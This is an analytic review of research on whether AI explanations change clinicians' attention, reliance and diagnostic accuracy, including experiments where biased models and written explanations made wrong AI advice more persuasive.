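*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar assistant that a hospital in Brussels introduced. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. They volunteered less feedback than users in the earlier pilot, and Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals also need automated monitoring. An obvious thing to monitor would be how often users open a source.

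Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested an interface in which clicking a sentence in an AI summary opens the original note at the matching line. Forty-six clinicians tried it on invented patient charts while the researchers recorded them on video. The clinicians could check as many or as few sentences as they liked, so the study was a good opportunity to count clicks, but its numerical outcomes were ratings: 86 out of 100 for usability, and a score for how likely participants were to recommend the interface. Participants said they valued being able to check a sentence with one click, which doesn't tell us how often they would do it at work. Two of the three authors work for a company, Abstractive Health.

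If hospitals published how often clinicians open cited sources, the rate would depend heavily on whether they counted per answer or per citation. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, put 150 prompts to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, and got 4,979 citations, or about 33 per answer. A doctor who opened one source for every answer would seem fairly conscientious, but would have opened only 3% of the citations. Opening all 33 sources for one answer, at 30 seconds each, would take more than 15 minutes.

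An opening rate averaged across all tasks can also hide large differences between users. At Duke, the most intensive fifth of users accounted for 59% of the tasks, so the average would mostly describe them. Opening rates would also be useful for model cards. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed US rule from ONC, would stop requiring these cards in certified record software.

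### What gaze and clicks can miss

A doctor who knows a risk score well can take in its three terms in a second or two, and an eye-tracker would record very little attention. A long look may mean that a doctor is confused, as seems to have happened with the Bayesian network in Pavia. *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* cites research linking longer or more frequent fixations on a record screen to high mental demand.

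Usage records can also underestimate how much clinicians use the explanations of transparent models, because a clinician may already have learned the model. In the invented infection score, raised lactate adds 1.5 for every patient. After a few shifts a doctor would know this, and could tell from the patient's results why the score was high. The log would record that she never opened the explanation, even though she was using what she had learned from it. This is much less likely with a complicated black box, where the effect of lactate may differ from one patient to the next. A low opening rate is therefore weaker evidence of neglect for a short point score than for a SHAP display.

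Logs can also overstate attention. A panel may open automatically, or a doctor may click through it to reach something else.

Simulations change behaviour in ways that are hard to correct for. The Imperial doctors wore tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a rucksack, had no time pressure, and saw the explanations on a television far larger than a normal hospital screen. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. These conditions probably made them look at the explanations more than they would on a busy ward. But no real patient could come to harm, which may have made them less careful.

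Even a doctor who reads the supporting evidence may not catch an AI's error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then read an AI answer with its sources and judge whether each source supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

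The sources may not have caused these changes of mind. A physician already persuaded by the answer might read its sources more generously, and the more plausible wrong answers might come with more convincing sources. But a usage log could have recorded all 48 decisions as cases in which the physician checked the evidence, including the 17 in which they abandoned a correct answer.

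## Do explanations change what clinicians decide?

A clinician can read an explanation carefully without changing her decision. To find out whether explanations change decisions, researchers need to compare what clinicians decide without AI, with a prediction alone, and with the same prediction plus an explanation. Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of the prediction, and comparing the last two measures what the explanation adds.

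Some studies don't include a condition in which clinicians see a model's predictions without explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted outcomes for patients with lung cancer, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would come under control rose from 57% to 65%. That result is useful to a hospital deciding whether to install the tool, but the physicians might have improved just as much with the predictions alone.

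Those predictions came from a logistic regression. But most of the experiments that do isolate the effect of the explanation used post-hoc explanations of more complex models, so they are indirect evidence about transparent models.

### How researchers measure reliance

When clinicians estimate a number, such as a risk or an age, researchers often calculate the weight of advice. This is how far a person moves towards the model's figure, as a share of the distance they could have moved:

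weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves toward a model's estimate, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it. Suppose she puts a patient's risk of death at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40%, and revises hers to 25%. She has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so her weight of advice is 0.25. If a similar doctor who also saw an explanation moved from 20% to 30%, her weight of advice would be 0.5, and the explanation would seem to have added 0.25.

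The formula is undefined when the doctor's initial estimate matches the model's, because the distance the doctor could move is zero. When the two estimates are very close, a trivial change can produce a very large value. The formula also doesn't measure whether reliance is appropriate, because a doctor who abandons a correct estimate for the model's wrong one scores 1.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually count how often clinicians agree with the model or give the correct answer.

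### Experiments in which the explanation added little

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 12 written cases of sepsis, choosing doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. For each case, they saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The AI, called the AI Clinician, was trained on the records of about 17,000 patients. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

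When doctors saw only the recommendation, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors gave the same patients unaided. When they also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. For the blood pressure drug, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Doctors took 79 seconds a case with the recommendation alone and 83 with the explanation, so unless they saved time elsewhere, they can't have spent long reading it.

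These figures don't rule out a small effect. The researchers counted differences in either direction, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would produce some shift even if the AI had no influence. Seeing other doctors' doses was associated with a shift of 70 ml an hour, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.872).

The explanation was also poorly suited to helping doctors judge the recommended dose. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the same doses for everyone in a group. Its explanation listed the five features that contributed most to placing the patient in a group. Doctors could learn from the list how the program had classified the patient, but not why the dose should suit that group. Several doctors said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

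In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) built an interactive display for the same AI Clinician and had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while using it on real cases. Explanations made the clinicians consider the AI more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not appear to change how often the clinicians agreed with it.

A yes-or-no measure of agreement leaves out much of how these clinicians used the recommendations, though. Some ignored every recommendation, some accepted at least part of each one, and some either followed a recommendation fully or overrode it entirely. Others followed some aspects of a recommendation while adjusting or delaying the rest, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiating". A clinician who gives the recommended fluid but holds back the drug may count as disagreeing, even though the AI has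 affected the treatment. Explanations could therefore influence which parts clinicians accept without changing the overall agreement rate.

Both sepsis experiments used the AI Clinician, so they may share its weaknesses. Critics object that its recommendations often differ from what bedside clinicians consider good care, and explaining a recommendation does not remove that difference.

Diprose and colleagues (2020) surveyed 170 physicians about a hypothetical calculator for the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* describes how the physicians saw a risk estimate, presented in different ways, and a recommendation about what to do with the patient. What they intended to do for the patient did not differ by explanation method, even though 88% preferred explainable AI to the alternative. *Trading off accuracy and explainability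 in AI decision-making* reports the 88% figure but points out that the survey did not make physicians choose between explainability and accuracy, so their preference may be weaker than the figure suggests.

In a study of brain scans, an AI's predictions clearly improved neurosurgeons' accuracy, but its explanations added little. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, enrolled 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. Each read 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and judged whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade. For every scan, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction, answered again, saw a saliency map as the explanation, and answered once more. Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% once the saliency map was added. The gain from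 the map amounts to about one extra correct scan for every five neurosurgeons and was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

The AI was right about 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%, and the neurosurgeons had almost reached that accuracy before they saw a saliency map. To do much better, they would have had to spot the AI's three mistakes. Jin and colleagues think the main reason the map didn't help is that, like most saliency maps, it marked regions without describing what mattered in them. They had chosen this type of map from 16 types because it best reflected the model's computation, so the problem was probably not that it misrepresented the model.

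In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians five rounds of ten breast images. The clinicians worked alone in the first round and saw only the AI's classification of each image as healthy, benign or malignant in the second. The later rounds added the probability of each class, then the tumour's estimated location, then locations at high and low confidence. More explanation did not always increase trust or improve diagnoses. But everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have masked a benefit or created the appearance of one. Some of the explanations were also closer to extra output, since the probability of a tumour doesn't show why the AI detected one.

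### What ten readers can and cannot show

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed. Sonographers normally measure the fetus and consult a growth chart, but here the participants had to judge by eye from ultrasound images of the head, which they aren't trained to do. They estimated the age in 65 images unaided, then did the task again with a model's estimates, and a third time with explanations as well. The rounds were at least a day apart. The explanations matched parts of each image to parts of images from the model's training data.

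The average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 with the model's estimates and 14.3 with explanations added. The weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 with the explanations. Adding explanations made no statistically significant difference to either measure.

The non-significant result doesn't show that the explanations had no effect, because the same data may fit a useful effect just as well. The paper lists how much each participant's error changed between the last two stages. Six people improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. From these ten figures we can calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well, which runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. An improvement of 4.5 days would be more than half the benefit of the predictions themselves, which was 7.8 days.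 We therefore can't tell from this study whether the explanations were very helpful or slightly harmful.

A study's power is the chance that it will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. If explanations really do reduce the average error by 1.4 days, and readers vary as much as these ten did, a study with ten readers would detect the benefit only about one time in seven. Reaching 80% power, the usual target, would take about 80 readers. With only ten, the true benefit would have to be about 4.3 days.

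Recruiting more readers would reduce the uncertainty much more than showing each reader more images. Each reader saw 65 images, which was enough to measure individual performance fairly well. The uncertainty comes mostly from differences in how readers responded, which only more readers can average out.

Nicolson and colleagues compared the two stages with a test designed for separate groups, which gave a p-value of 0.6. Because the same ten people completed both stages, a test on each person's change would be more sensitive. It gives a p-value of about 0.35, which is still far from significant.

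Some participants also changed their behaviour a lot, which the average doesn't show. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped revealing its predictions. This hurt their accuracy because the model's average error was only 9.4 days. A third participant agreed with the model every time in both stages and wrote that if it had proved accurate, that was "as much explanation as I need". This is close to Lipton's argument that good accuracy figures should be enough for trust.

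So explanations may change decisions a great deal while barely changing the average, if they move some people's estimates towards the model's and others' away from it. But some of the individual changes are probably due to chance, and participants always saw the explanations last, after doing the task twice. Repeating the prediction-only stage would have shown how much people's estimates drift without new information.

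### Experiments in which explanations moved people

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations had a significant effect on how far participants followed an AI's advice. The study had only 28 participants, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each read a patient's history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the AI's prediction and estimated again. They did this for one patient with the prediction alone and for another with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that had most influenced the prediction and showed which diagnoses missing from the patient's history would have changed it.

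The median weight of advice was 0 for the prediction alone and 0.31 with the explanation (p = 0.002), so at least half the participants did not change their estimate after seeing only the prediction. With the explanation, a typical participant who began at 60% would have ended at about 72%.

The clinicians didn't much like the explanation, even though it influenced their decisions. One doctor said it made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process". They also didn't report significantly more trust in the version with explanations, or a significantly stronger intention to use it. Panigutti and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have played a role. That would fit an experiment outside medicine, cited by Nagendran and colleagues, in which explanations made people follow an AI more closely but good explanations had no more influence than poor ones.

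The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Each participant contributed only one pair of estimates per condition. The AI gave a yes-or-no prediction, which the researchers treated as an estimate of 100%, but even someone who fully believed it might reasonably have given a much lower estimate. Their version of the formula also ignores whether participants moved toward the AI's prediction or away from it. A nurse who lowered her estimate from 60% to 48% would score the same 0.3 as one who raised it to 72%. If the explanation made some participants doubt the prediction, that would also have increased the published figure.

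*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) had a much larger sample of 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each reviewed eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and the researchers analysed the answers for six of them. For some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120).

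The evidence that the arrows helped the non-specialists more than the radiologists is weak, although the paper's title credits the benefit to the non-specialists. The p-value is just below 0.05 for the non-specialists and above it for the radiologists, but the two groups' improvements differ by only 2.3 points. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a gap at least this large would arise about half the time if the arrows helped both groups equally. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right about most of the X-rays.

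These explanations were unusually good. A senior radiologist had placed the arrows and written the diagnoses, although half the participants believed an AI system had produced them and the rest believed a radiologist had. Each arrow pointed to the abnormality, so physicians could judge it using their own training. The advice was also always correct, which meant physicians counted as accurate whenever they agreed with it. The study therefore showed only that the arrows made physicians more likely to accept correct advice.

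*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (Hur and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of explanation with 63 clinicians. The clinicians worked through six written cases and saw either the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result and chart with a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one condition. Clinicians accepted the advice most when they had the clinical interpretation. Among residents, for example, the average weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the advice they are given, was 0.51 for the result alone, 0.59 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and the clinical interpretation.

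This is good evidence that the content of an explanation can matter, because the same clinicians saw all three versions. But nobody saw the clinical interpretation without the SHAP chart, so the study doesn't show that it would work equally well alone. Clinicians who reported more trust and satisfaction also tended to accept more advice, so attitudes matched behaviour better than in Panigutti and colleagues' experiment.

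In the other experiments, though, trust did not reliably predict reliance. Sivaraman and colleagues describe earlier studies in which explanations tended to increase trust even when that trust was unwarranted. In their own experiment, clinicians became more confident but did not agree with the AI more often. Participants in the gestational-age study became more accurate with AI, but their average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 when they saw explanations, a change small enough to be due to chance.

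An explanation might also change how sure clinicians are rather than what they decide. DHInsights, a digital health site, reports an experiment in which explanations written by a large language model did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy beyond the prediction alone, though the physicians became better at knowing when they were right. That could matter if an unsure doctor orders another test or asks a colleague, but a study that only counts correct diagnoses would not measure this.

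### Why the results differ

Too few comparable experiments exist to determine whether explanations change clinicians' decisions just by counting how many found an effect. *Clinical XAI* reviewed 97 studies of medical explanation methods from 2019 to 2024 and found that only a minority reported any validation involving clinicians.

Sample size explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. Low power could easily have hidden a moderate effect in the studies with 10, 24, 28 or 35 participants. It is less likely to have done so in Diprose and colleagues' survey of 170 physicians, and Panigutti and colleagues found an effect with only 28 people. But significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true effect, because only an unusually large difference reaches significance when power is low.

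The results don't vary consistently with the type of task either. Explanations helped physicians reading chest X-rays but made little difference to neurosurgeons reading MRI scans. They affected estimates of heart attack risk but not what physicians intended to do about a possible clot in the lungs.

These studies don't clearly support many researchers' expectation that explanations matter most to people with less expertise. The sonographers, who had no training in judging gestational age by eye, showed no clear average benefit. In Hur and colleagues' study, senior faculty doctors responded more than residents. The senior doctors' weight of advice rose from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Nagendran and colleagues found no meaningful link between years of experience and how closely doctors followed the AI.

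The kind of explanation seems more likely to matter. Physicians could compare the arrows on the X-rays and the clinical interpretations with their own medical knowledge. A saliency map, or a list of the features that put a patient in one of 750 groups, gives them much less to compare. Hur and colleagues' direct comparison supports this idea, but another study's results don't. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested an AI tool with three kinds of supporting information: the algorithm's accuracy figures, the contribution of each feature, and similar examples. Participants recommended a confirmatory test for between 40% and 51% of the negative cases, depending on which kind they saw, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.387). With the Centor score, an ordinary point score for strep throat, the figure was 30%. The tool and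 the score differed in their predictions as well as their explanations, so the lower figure isn't evidence that clinicians respond differently to a transparent model.

Another possibility is that an explanation has more effect on people whom the prediction alone has not persuaded. The weights of advice broadly fit this:

| Participants | Prediction alone | With fullest explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
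| Panigutti and colleagues, mostly nurses (medians) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hur and colleagues, faculty | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Hur and colleagues, residents | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Hur and colleagues, fellows | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Nicolson and colleagues, sonographers and a registrar | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

The gain is generally smaller where the prediction alone had already moved people a long way. This is partly because someone who has gone 65% of the way to the model's figure has less far left to go. The groups also differ in their tasks and explanations, and there are exceptions. In Hur and colleagues' study, clinicians from surgical departments began at 0.48 and reached only 0.58. But the pattern would help explain the result for the neurosurgeons, who were nearly as accurate as the AI before they saw a saliency map. Nagendran and colleagues likewise suggest that the recommendation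 alone may have moved most of their doctors as far as they were willing to go.

If explanations mainly persuade people who were hesitant to follow the advice, their value depends on whether that hesitation was justified. Panigutti and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice, so accepting more of it could only help. A study also needs some wrong advice to test whether explanations make clinicians more discerning or just more compliant. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* included wrong advice deliberately. Nicolson and colleagues' model made errors, so they could measure how often participants responded appropriately, moving towards the prediction when it was closer to the truth than their own estimate and not doing so when it was further away. Participants responded appropriately for 65.8% of images with the prediction alone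 and 69.2% with the explanation. With only ten participants, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

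## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

Several teams have deliberately included wrong advice to test whether explanations help people reject a model's mistakes. These studies had far more participants than the one by Nicolson and colleagues, in which ten people estimated gestational age. The explanations mostly helped little, and some made the mistakes harder to reject.

### Three ways to miss an error

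Suppose a faulty lactate sample leads the invented infection score to put a patient's risk of death at 33%. The doctor may never look at the terms behind the figure. If she does, they may not help, for example because the software has shortened the list and left out lactate. Or she may read that raised lactate added 1.5, remember that lactate often rises in severe infections, and accept the 33% more readily than if she had seen the number alone.

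So an explanation can go unread, fail to reveal the error, or make the error more persuasive. A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. Displaying an explanation more prominently might help if doctors have been overlooking it, but would make things worse if it leads them to accept bad advice.

To show that an explanation made errors more persuasive, researchers have to compare how often people accept wrong advice with and without it. If they find no difference, people may not have read the explanation, or they may have read it and found it unhelpful. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some evidence of reading, such as gaze data, comprehension questions, or answers that change when the content of the explanation changes.

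### A regression with nothing hidden

The cleanest test of full transparency did not involve clinicians. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's output. Both groups got identical predictions from each version of the model, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the presentation.

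The model had a flaw: it added $350,000 to the predicted price for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which added $1.05 million to its predicted price. They showed it at the end of the session, after mostly ordinary apartments.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who had the model's help priced this apartment higher than people who didn't. Among those with the model, people who could see its weights did worse than those who couldn't, because they stayed closer to the inflated prediction (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 new participants, cut prices to a tenth in case New York's prices had confused the first group. It produced the same result.

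People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict for a new apartment, so at least some of them must have read the weights. Anyone who asked whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment was really worth another $350,000 could also have found the flaw.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the result to information overload. In their view, people busy with the model's numbers paid less attention to the apartment and did not notice its odd layout. The eight-feature model with visible weights, which put the most information on the screen, produced the worst performance on ordinary apartments too.

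They tested this account in the fourth experiment, with 800 people. Half were told in a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights once again followed the inflated predictions more closely than people who didn't. With it, the gap vanished for one unusual apartment (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for another (p = 0.10).

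The message clearly helped, but I don't think this settles why the weights did harm.

The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights probably wouldn't overload people. They may instead have found the predicted price more believable once they could see a calculation behind it. A warning that the apartment is unusual would counter both distraction and persuasion, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

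The harm also disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that estimating first led people to notice the strange layouts.

Doctors know much more about patients than most people know about Manhattan apartments, and might immediately spot a clinical detail as unusual as the third bathroom. The researchers caution that experts, or people working in medicine, might respond differently. But the experiments suggest that showing a model's workings can do harm.

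### A deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had biased. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists a separate biased model for each diagnosis.

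A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes as saliency maps, or heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
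|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the accurate model raised it, and most of the loss remained when clinicians could see the heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, and conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

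That claim is a little stronger than the interval supports. The interval is compatible with heatmaps that slightly increased the damage and with heatmaps that undid nearly two-thirds of it. By a rough calculation from the interval, an experiment this precise would detect heatmaps that undid half the damage only about 60% of the time. The experiment does give good evidence that heatmaps don't undo all the damage. This matters because, as the researchers note, recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a way to limit the effects of model errors.

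The accuracy figures don't show why the heatmaps helped so little. Clinicians may have paid them little attention, or studied them and seen nothing suspicious. There is no sign here that the heatmaps made the biased predictions more persuasive, although the interval doesn't rule out a small effect.

### A placebo explanation

An explanation might also persuade people simply by being there. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* is one of the few papers to test this.

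In the experiment, 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three of them wrong. In one case, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with a history of hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines favour other drugs. A recommendation came with no explanation or with one of three kinds:

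- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated each drug for each patient. A choice scored 1 if they considered it among the best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, they averaged 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.262 with the features and 0.327 with the prescribing rules.

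The researchers conclude that explanations can worsen over-reliance, emphasising that the score of 0.262 was significantly lower than the score without a recommendation (p = 0.004). But that comparison combines the effect of the wrong recommendation with the effect of the explanation. Comparing 0.262 with 0.298, the score with the wrong recommendation alone, isolates the effect of the explanation, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.3 for that difference. The list of features may have made bad advice more persuasive, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

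The placebo result is more informative. Clinicians who saw an empty explanation did no worse than those who saw none, so there is little reason to think that the mere presence of an explanation persuaded them to follow the model. The prescribing rules didn't clearly help them either, even though the rules included reasons to avoid particular drugs.

Many of these clinicians hardly relied on the recommendations. Correct recommendations raised their average score only to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. Explanations can't do much to reduce over-reliance among clinicians who rarely follow the recommendations.

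### Text that argues for the model's answer

The evidence of persuasion is clearer for written explanations. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students. They aimed to recruit people who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant reviewed 80 X-rays, all with a suggested finding such as pneumonia. Twenty came with the suggestion alone, 20 also had a saliency map, 20 also had a written explanation, and 20 had both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

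Three radiologists had separately rated how factually correct each explanation was. An explanation can be factually correct and still support a wrong diagnosis. For instance, a model might correctly describe a shadow at the base of the left lung but wrongly conclude that the patient has pneumonia.

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were less accurate with written explanations alone than with saliency maps alone (by 6.2%) or with both (by 7.3%). In those cases, if the explanation was comparatively accurate, participants who read the text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

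Participants also liked the written explanations best. They judged the AI with saliency maps to be on average 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the same classifier produced both sets of suggestions. A hospital that chose between these displays by surveying its doctors might therefore pick the one that made the AI's mistakes hardest to catch.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a similar pattern among 623 members of the public. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Participants judged whether each photograph of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images.

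| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People followed the AI more closely but did not get better at judging when to follow it.

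Written explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 points overall, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, but this average obscures their effect when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The average effect was positive because each participant saw ten correct predictions and only two wrong ones. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, adding explanations would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the average benefit would grow, but explanations would still leave patients whose predictions were wrong worse off.

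In both experiments, the software produced a diagnosis first and then generated text to fit it, so the text supported the diagnosis whether or not it was right. Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but irregular mole that the AI classified as melanoma. The explanation matched the mole's features to the standard warning signs and included the words "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The explanations rarely contained invented features and more often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

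Newer language models would probably describe a mole more accurately than GPT-4V did. Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that more accurate descriptions alone wouldn't solve the problem, because accurate statements supporting a wrong diagnosis misled people most.

### Were the physicians really harder to fool?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and describe them as resilient to the AI's errors. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu sums up the contrast: "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". This is less reassuring for medicine than it sounds, because the physicians did a different task and their results are harder to interpret than the quotation suggests.

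The physicians saw photographs of many skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI gave only its prediction and 17.7 when it added a written explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

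The physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy. If they did about as well unaided on the images that the AI got wrong, following the AI every time could have lowered their accuracy on those images by only about 11.5 points. Members of the public started at about 70% and lost between 14.6 and 21.1 points, more than the physicians could then have lost.

Accuracy also treats all wrong answers alike. If a physician would have answered "ringworm" but instead copies the AI's equally wrong "eczema", her score is still zero, even though the AI changed her answer. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a fairer test of resilience.

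Like members of the public, the physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. They may still be harder to fool than laypeople, since they can check a claim about a rash against their training, but the drop in accuracy, or its absence, is not good evidence that they are.

### What each experiment could detect

Persuasion is the easiest of the three failures to demonstrate because it leads to visibly worse decisions. These experiments differ in how much they can show about the other two.

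| Experiment and explanation | Sign that people read it | Could it reveal the error? | When the model was wrong, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, regression weights | Better guesses at the model's output | Yes, the bathroom weight was on display | Smaller corrections in three of four experiments |
| Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps | Not from accuracy alone | Only if the bias changed where the model looked | 2.3 points more accurate, not significant |
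| *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, list of features | Not from accuracy alone | Only if a listed feature clashed with the drug | Score 0.036 lower, not significant |
| Kayser and colleagues, text | About seven extra seconds per X-ray | Sometimes, if the text was visibly wrong | More agreement with the AI if the text was mostly accurate |
| Xu and colleagues, text for laypeople | Larger effect than other explanations | Rarely, because the text argued for the prediction | 6.5 points less accurate |

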